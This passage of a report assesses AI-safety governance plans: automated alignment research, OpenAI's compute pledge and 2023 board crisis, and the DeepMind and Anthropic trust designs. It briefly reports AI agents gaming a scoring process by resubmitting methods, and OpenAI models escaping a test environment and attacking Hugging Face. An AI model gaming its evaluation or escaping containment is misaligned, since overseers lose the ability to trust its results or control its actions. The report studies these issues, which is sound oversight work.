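The plan also assumed that an AI system could do alignment research well enough to be worth running at scale. Whether this was true didn't depend on the team receiving the promised 20 percent of compute. Companies have continued to rely on this assumption since the team disbanded. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post by frmsaul (2026), describes using AI to speed up safety research as the leading companies' main alignment strategy.

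*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence in its favour. In the study, AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on a single chip and receive a score. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see the test questions.

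The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method had closed. If a model answers honestly 40 percent of the time and training raises this to 70 percent, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method brings no improvement on even one test. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

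The agents found methods that worked on all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never been told about, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, which covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because each human had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

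A further experiment came closer to what OpenAI had proposed. Chen and colleagues had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is a small instance of one AI aligning a more capable one, but the two were almost equally capable, and OpenAI wanted a method that would keep working as the gap widened.

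These experiments needed little compute. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take about 75 hours of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues put the additional cost of running the agents at roughly $4 an hour per agent. Work of this kind does not require a fifth of a large company's chips. But Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and studying those would take many long, expensive runs.

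All of this work had a score to improve, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has none, because its tasks are loosely defined and their results are hard to check. An automated programme could therefore produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then fail to align the next model while believing they had succeeded. This could happen even if the AI doing the research was not trying to sabotage it.

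Agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments also sometimes cheated deliberately. The researchers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from a flagged attempt. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Judging which research is worth doing has proved harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test included only the 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated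 77 percent for other human researchers. Almost every model's results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few comparisons, each score has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of individual models means little. Because the answer key consists of human preferences, a model could in principle lose marks for a correct answer if the researchers were mistaken.

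Models choose experiments much better once somebody has defined the problem and the measure of success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. To reach the same result, the best expert attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

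The technical assumption has therefore held up better than the resource assumption, but only partly. By late 2026, AI systems could do useful alignment research on problems that people already knew how to measure. They could not yet reliably choose which safety research to pursue, an ability that a researcher at OpenAI's "roughly human level" would need.

### What assumption-based planning would have flagged

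A reader could have applied ABP in July 2023 using only the announcement. The assumption that the compute would arrive was load-bearing, because without the compute the team would have had to drop or shrink the last three steps. It was also vulnerable, because within four years a successful product could plausibly create new demand for chips, or a senior supporter could leave. A reader could have listed the second possibility without foreseeing the events of that November.

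The announcement gave no schedule for how many units the team would get and when, so the team could not point to a date on which OpenAI had fallen behind. A quarterly minimum would have been a usable signpost. In the example above, dividing the pledge evenly over time comes to 1.25 units a quarter, and a first budget below that would have been a warning within months.

No one outside the chain of command was responsible for the pledge, either. The executives who decided on the team's requests also had to allocate resources to products, and the team's best advocate, Sutskever, was one of its own leaders. His seniority probably looked like protection in 2023. ABP involves considering what would happen if that protection disappeared, and doing so might have led the team to look for a second sponsor or ask for a rule that managers could not cut its share without the board's approval.

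OpenAI also made no commitment to publish how much compute the team used, so outsiders could not notice a shortfall and learned of it only after the team had collapsed. A quarterly figure, even as a percentage of the amount pledged, would have revealed no technical secrets, only a rough idea of one team's budget. It would have been a signpost for outsiders and also a shaping action, since executives would have had to explain a low number.

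The team could have hedged by asking which experiments it would regret not having run if its compute stopped growing after the first quarter. It could have put work on small models first and sought compute from universities or other outside partners. The December 2023 paper shows that the team could produce research without all the promised compute, although Kahn does not report whether it had prepared to do so.

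The best time for Sutskever and Leike to ask for a schedule, an independent owner and regular figures was before OpenAI published the announcement on 5 July 2023. OpenAI was using their names to recruit outstanding researchers and to show that it took the problem seriously, so they had less to bargain with once the announcement was out.

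## The assumption that a board can overrule a company: OpenAI's nonprofit control

The OpenAI executives who refused the superalignment team's requests for compute answered to a nonprofit board, which controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, if he neglected the nonprofit's mission. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned five days later. The board did have the authority to dismiss him, but it had assumed that the company would stay intact when it did.

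### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Investors and employees would hold equity much as in a start-up, but with capped returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

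The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The subsidiary's main duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles for developing AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (April 2023) warned investors again that the subsidiary might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

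The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, held licences only to pre-AGI technology, according to OpenAI's description of its structure as quoted by Fortune (2024). In principle, the directors could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable product by declaring that it was AGI.

OpenAI had reserved the right to update these arrangements "as the world changes", and it had loosened one of them, the profit cap, before the crisis. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of Altman's dismissal, reports a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

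As a safety plan, the design depended on four things happening in order:

1. The board learns that the company is doing something dangerous or contrary to its mission.
2. The board is willing to act, even if this costs investors a great deal.
3. The board has the legal power to act.
4. The board's decision takes effect, because the staff, money and computing power stay with the company it controls.

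The founders used rules on directors' financial stakes to make the board willing to overrule the company, and legal control of the subsidiary to give it the power to do so. The board relied heavily on the executives it was supposed to supervise for its information. The 2019 announcement contains no provision for keeping the staff or the computing power. The agreements employees signed limited what the company owed them but did not oblige them to stay.

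### Five days in November 2023

In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, the chief executive. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In March 2019 the board had included five outsiders.

On Friday 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. In an announcement OpenAI (2023) posted the same day, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, though it expected him to stay at the company. It named Murati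 interim chief executive and wrote that it anticipated "a seamless transition".

That expectation failed within hours. Brockman resigned, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft's first response was to tell the Associated Press that it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien, 2023).

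Altman spent the weekend at his house in San Francisco running what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile". *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the phrase from a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Murati began trying to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

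On Monday 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board brought Altman back and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The first name on the letter was Murati, the board's own choice to succeed Altman, and Sutskever, the director who had delivered the dismissal, signed too, according to 中国企业家杂志.

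Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the turmoil put the sale in doubt. The signatures don't show how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because they feared the company would collapse.

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. In exchange, Altman returned without immediately regaining his board seat and accepted an outside investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out.

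### Which step failed

The board did have the legal power to act, since WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted within their discretion. Their decision failed to take effect because almost everything that made the company valuable could go elsewhere. Employees were free to resign, and Microsoft could afford to hire them. Microsoft also already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held licences to its existing technology. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with only the company's name, its charter and a few dozen staff.

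Murati believes this nearly happened. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned, which matched her testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit that spring. She helped bring him back, so she has a reason to say his return was necessary, but the number of signatures supports her account.

The board was also poorly informed. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that she had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She said the board did not get the information it needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing. Directors who learn of a product launch from social media can't count on hearing about a dangerous model in time.

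The events of November 2023 tested only part of the design, however. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of WilmerHale's findings, the board did not dismiss Sam Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It is not known whether 700 employees would have threatened to leave if the board had been trying to stop a dangerous model.

### Careless, misled or powerless

One explanation for the reversal is that the directors had too little reason to fire Altman, or failed to explain the reason they had. WilmerHale's summary partly supports this. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond. Shear's demand for evidence also supports this explanation, because the board had just hired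 him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

The former directors maintain that Altman had misled them. Toner told SRF that the board had concluded it could no longer trust him. Farrow and Marantz report that Sutskever had collected 70 pages of Slack messages to make the case against Altman and Brockman. According to thezvi, Sutskever sent them to the other directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. People on a call after the dismissal told Farrow and Marantz that the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and that he replied that he could not change his personality. Altman does not recall saying so. Murati also testified that she had concerns about his leadership. Toner testified that Murati was watching to see how things would turn out, without realising that she was the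 one deciding it.

Others doubt that the design could have constrained the company. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist that, in their experience, self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. The consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company had in effect taken control of the nonprofit that was supposed to run it.

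These accounts are compatible, because the first two concern why and how the board acted, while the last concerns why it lost. Microsoft could have hired the staff even if the dismissal had been fully justified, but a better explanation could have changed how many of them wanted to go. Murati shared some of the directors' worries, and Shear had no history with Altman's management team. "Never" is therefore too strong, since the board could probably overrule the chief executive as long as most employees would accept its decision. It had not secured that support before it acted.

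### The attempt to end nonprofit control

Investors' terms soon put further pressure on the design. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a board seat, according to The Fletcher School. Late that year, OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion from several investors. The money would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business with no cap on profits.

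Under the plan OpenAI (2024) published in December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation are free to pursue public goals even when this reduces profits, whereas directors of an ordinary company usually have to put investors first. The 2019 design was stricter because it required the mission to take priority over profit.

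In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a coalition of critics argued that OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to making sure AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. The founders had chosen a nonprofit because they thought a company with ordinary profit motives would endanger the public. The coalition argued that a charity with that purpose could not simply give up control in exchange for a larger endowment. It addressed the letter to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where OpenAI operates. Both can enforce a charity's purpose in court.

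In May 2025, after discussions with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general, OpenAI reversed course. The nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation, but the caps on profit would be removed. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did now that several were competing.

OpenAI completed what it calls its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

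Whether this exchange was fair depends on what the old rights were worth. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received all profit above a certain level, which would have been most of the profit if OpenAI had far exceeded expectations. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

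### The attorneys general's conditions

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of share, Class N, and from the conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), since its 26 percent stake would not normally be enough. Delaware's attorney general obtained nearly identical terms in a separate statement. Together they repair parts of the original design.

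The memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the Foundation's directors, an important role in getting information from the company. The committee's chair must not be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives any safety information the company's directors receive.

To make directors more willing to act, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This restriction does not apply to other decisions. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and within a year at least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair had to serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

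The committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although the memorandum does not call that power "sole". The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

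The conditions do much less to ensure that a decision takes effect. The company must supply the Foundation with the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. But the memorandum does not address a mass resignation or a supplier withdrawing computing power. The notice period gives officials time to examine a legal transaction, but the 2023 crisis involved no such transaction and was over in five days.

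### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's 2024 lawsuit could have put the restructuring before a court. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of his original 26. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, all before Altman's dismissal. The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place without settling whether the company had followed its mission. Musk promised to appeal, and in July the judge appointed a mediator for his antitrust and other remaining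 claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). For now, the two attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to enforce the nonprofit's control. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that states rarely intervene in a company's charter, so enforcement depends on future attorneys general staying interested.

### The structure in late 2026

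The trial also produced the best evidence that the new arrangement can restrain the company. Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour, but adds that nobody outside knows when the delays happened or why. Kolter's experience suggests that the board's narrower powers work in ordinary conditions, since a short delay harms the company far less than losing its chief executive would. It does not show what would happen if the committee blocked a major release for a year.

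A more serious test of how well the board is informed came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so a committee that depends on it for information could hardly have known sooner. The coalition does not know whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures of the same kind. It also found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety".

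In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and safety committee. He can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote there. His appointment gave the Foundation a second director who is not on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine directors sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, calls this level of separation the bare minimum. It also objects to directors' outside interests. For example, it reports that Altman and D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it.

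The Foundation had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this is its stake in OpenAI, so a decision that hurts the company would also shrink the charity's own budget. The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions is partly meant to stop them from weighing that loss.

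### What was visible before November 2023

Anyone who applied ABP to the 2019 announcement could have found the assumption that failed. OpenAI wrote that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and would attract staff with equity. The board would have little real authority if OpenAI lost either the computing power or the staff, so the assumption that both would stay was load-bearing. It was also vulnerable, because an outside company with enough money could plausibly offer the staff new jobs. By the autumn of 2023, newspapers had reported that Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing power, and that employees were about to sell shares at a high price.

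Hardly anyone could have predicted that nine in ten employees would sign a letter within three days. There were also reasons to be confident in the board's control, since Microsoft had no board seat and every investor had accepted in writing that the mission came first. ABP would have required planners to ask what the board would control if the staff left, but not to predict the letter.

There were two earlier warning signs that the board might not be able to overrule the company. The number of outside directors had fallen from five to three, which left fewer people to supervise the company and defend an unpopular decision. The directors had also known since late 2022 that the company had launched ChatGPT without telling all of them.

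The shaping actions that would have addressed the danger most directly were difficult. OpenAI could have found a second supplier of computing power, or asked Microsoft to guarantee its supply for a fixed period after any change of leadership. It could also have asked Microsoft not to recruit its staff in bulk during a dispute with the board, though such a promise might have raised antitrust problems. The best time to ask was before OpenAI took Microsoft's money, but it was then a laboratory of about 100 people with few other ways to raise billions. An easier option was for the outside directors to meet senior staff regularly, so that employees would know them and tell them about problems.

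Hedging would have been easier. If the directors had imagined on the Thursday that most of the staff would threaten to resign by Monday, they might have prepared a written account of their evidence for employees to read. They could have made sure that Murati would stand by the decision, called Microsoft early enough to discuss it, and promised that the share sale would go ahead under any chief executive. But each of these steps would have let more people know in advance, and Altman could have used the warning to organise against the board. RAND's researchers recognised that a hedge can provoke what it guards against, and compared some hedges to backing away from a wild animal. A board might reasonably choose secrecy over preparation, but WilmerHale found that these directors had not expected to destabilise the company, which suggests that they never weighed the two.

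The same question will arise again when OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Employees will then be able to sell their shares more easily, and investors will react within minutes to a halted release. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's right of approval will remain in force after the sale.

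## Governance designs meant to bind more firmly: DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 but could not keep him out. The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic tried to set up governance that would be harder to override. DeepMind's founders asked Google, which already owned their company, for legal independence and did not get it. Anthropic's founders gave an outside trust the right to choose most of the company's directors. The trust kept that right when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, but no public event has tested whether it would overrule management.

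### DeepMind's agreement with Google

DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, could have stayed independent, but it sold itself to Google in 2014 for cash and computing power. The two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, according to a 9to5Google report on a story in the Economist's magazine 1843. The agreement was meant to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

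The founders had leverage when they asked for this, because Google still needed their consent to the sale. But the evidence for the agreement is thin. The account rests on one person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board. All three founders were rumoured to be members. If so, the board was probably not independent of DeepMind, even if it was independent of Google. 9to5Google thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but that is hard to judge without the text. Under the reported terms, the board's control began only with AGI, so Google could use DeepMind's less advanced inventions as it liked.

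### Seven years without independence

DeepMind's leaders wanted more than an ethics board and negotiated with Google for years. According to The Verge (2021), summarising Parmy Olson's reporting in the Wall Street Journal, the founders suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were developing. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that a partial spin-out was another option. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. Singh adds that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Neither company has explained how this board relates to the one in the earlier agreement.

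The founders' plan assumed that Google would grant DeepMind autonomy after buying it, but Google had no need to do so. It was already paying for DeepMind's large losses, and although the founders could threaten to leave, they would have had to leave the laboratory behind. Google could refuse without acting in bad faith, since under the founders' proposal it might have gone on paying for research it no longer controlled. The reports of the talks do not mention any promise of independence by Google, so the founders' assumption seems to have failed without Google breaking a promise.

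In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up its work. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had led DeepMind since the start, stepped down as chief executive, and nobody replaced him. Three anonymous engineers told Fortune, in *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), that the laboratory was losing some of its independence as power moved from London to Google's headquarters in California. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson said instead that Hassabis was taking on a larger role in science and long-term strategy.

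The plan was secret in 2014, so the founders could have applied ABP to it but outsiders could not. The founders might have seen that Google would lose very little by refusing them independence once the sale had gone through. A year of talks without a signed document would have been a reasonable signpost. The useful shaping action would have been to write independence into the sale contract, with a date, alongside the ethics board, though Google might then have paid less or walked away.

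### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and wrote their safeguards into the company while they still controlled it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders obliged them to accept it, even if they had thought him unfit to run the site (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that obligation.

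The founders did not think this was enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of the design, points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Directors may consider the public, but they still answer to investors. Anthropic therefore created a trust to hold a special class of stock, Class T. This stock pays nothing, but it lets the five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in the company, elect and remove some of the directors.

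The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, and it kept to that schedule. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board, which by then had seven seats.

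The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company's charter. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks a tie, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted him and the other two directors chosen by shareholders. There is no sign that such a vote arose.

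Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and, according to the 2023 account, elect their own successors. In later announcements, Anthropic has added that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic", which could mean anything from a formality to something close to a veto.

The trust has no direct power over the company's decisions. It advises the board and helps approve the company's risk reports, but it can't dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can only replace directors, who could then dismiss him. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, but this may overstate its power. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to notice of certain actions,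 and loops found the same in the charter. For example, the company has to warn the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trust could stop the transfer only through its directors.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and designed it to be changeable. The company expected most changes to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that nobody was likely to get such a structure right on the first try, but that it should become harder to undo as the stakes rose.

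### What the listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust will elect a majority of the board. It also introduces a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. This share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

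The founders' percentage of the votes stays the same however many shares the company sells. If ordinary shareholders have 1,000 votes, the Class F share has about 1,004. If Anthropic issues ordinary shares carrying another 1,000 votes, the Class F share gets about 1,004 more. A majority of the founders decides how to cast them. If they cannot agree, the votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

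| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust chooses | Four of seven, with one seat empty | Four of seven, one of whom needs a board committee's consent |
| Other directors | Two elected by common shareholders, one by investors with preferred shares | Three, in elections where the founders have 50.1 percent of the votes |
| Removing the trust without its consent | A supermajority of stockholders | All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders |

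According to an Associated Press report summarised in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and nominates a seventh, who may hold the deciding vote. The company cannot appoint or remove that director unless the board's nominating committee agrees, and the founders will probably control the committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to make such decisions. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The exemption has therefore helped the founders gain a say over the trust's most important appointment.

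The new rule for removing the trust protects it well against outside investors, who cannot remove it unless every founder agrees. It protects the trust much less against the founders if they are united.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need years to replace all the directors. The trust would then have the most influence over who runs Anthropic.

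### Criticisms and Anthropic's replies

The main early criticism was that the trust might have no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, argued that the trust agreement could easily leave the trustees powerless in practice, even if nobody intended that, and that outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not published it. In October 2026, loops made a similar complaint, that the charter referred to a second unpublished document, a voting agreement, which might restrict how the trust appointed directors.

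The prospectus settled part of this argument by showing that Anthropic gave the trust real power to choose directors, but that the founders can take it away if they have enough support. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita said that if the trust's side wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help. Both accounts include the employees, which suggests that the founders could not do it alone.

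OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board, but Anthropic's staff could defeat theirs by voting. They own an estimated $232 billion of the company, so a long delay to a major model would cost many of them a lot of money. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and much of that would presumably fall due whether or not it had a new model to sell. But many employees joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and some might side with the trust.

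Mowshowitz also criticizes the choice of trustees, who he thinks look more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Recent appointments support his view. The founding trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, but the trust has since added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic said Bernanke's judgment would help it anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, which is useful but doesn't help much in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

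Anthropic answers the complaint about amendments as it did in 2023, by saying that an untested design has to be adjustable. In the prospectus, it says that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It defends the founders' votes by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to an early copy of the filing quoted in The Straits Times article *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amodei made a clear commitment on the day of the listing, but he is the executive whom the trust is supposed to restrain. He promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

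Anthropic can cite one costly decision. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped the company delay a general release, but that the company believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time. Because the two sides agreed, the episode doesn't show what the trust would do if they disagreed.

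### Signs that the trust is weakening

Relying on the trust means assuming that it would overrule management in a serious dispute and that its decision would hold. Nobody has shown this assumption to be false, but it is vulnerable because a dispute over a profitable model could plausibly arise within a few years.

The easiest warning sign to track is a vacancy in one of the trust's four seats. An observer might decide in advance that a vacancy should last no more than three months, a limit the trust had already exceeded by October 2026. It would be a stronger warning if the nominating committee refused the trust's nominee, or if someone proposed reducing the trust's powers, shortening the notice it receives or dissolving it. As a listed company, Anthropic must promptly disclose new directors and changes to its charter, so outsiders should learn of these events within days.

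Outsiders may never learn that management has overridden an objection. Anthropic's trust has no known duty to report its disagreements, and the first public sign might come when a trustee or director resigns and explains why. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting the trustees publish a short statement each year on whether they had objected to a release and what happened next. It could also set a deadline for filling the trust's seats.

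Governments and customers have little influence over the trust, but they can hedge by arranging outside tests of Anthropic's models that do not require the board's permission. They would need to start early, because the founders and employees could agree to remove the trust much faster than a government could set up a testing programme.

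## The assumption that a number tracks risk: compute thresholds

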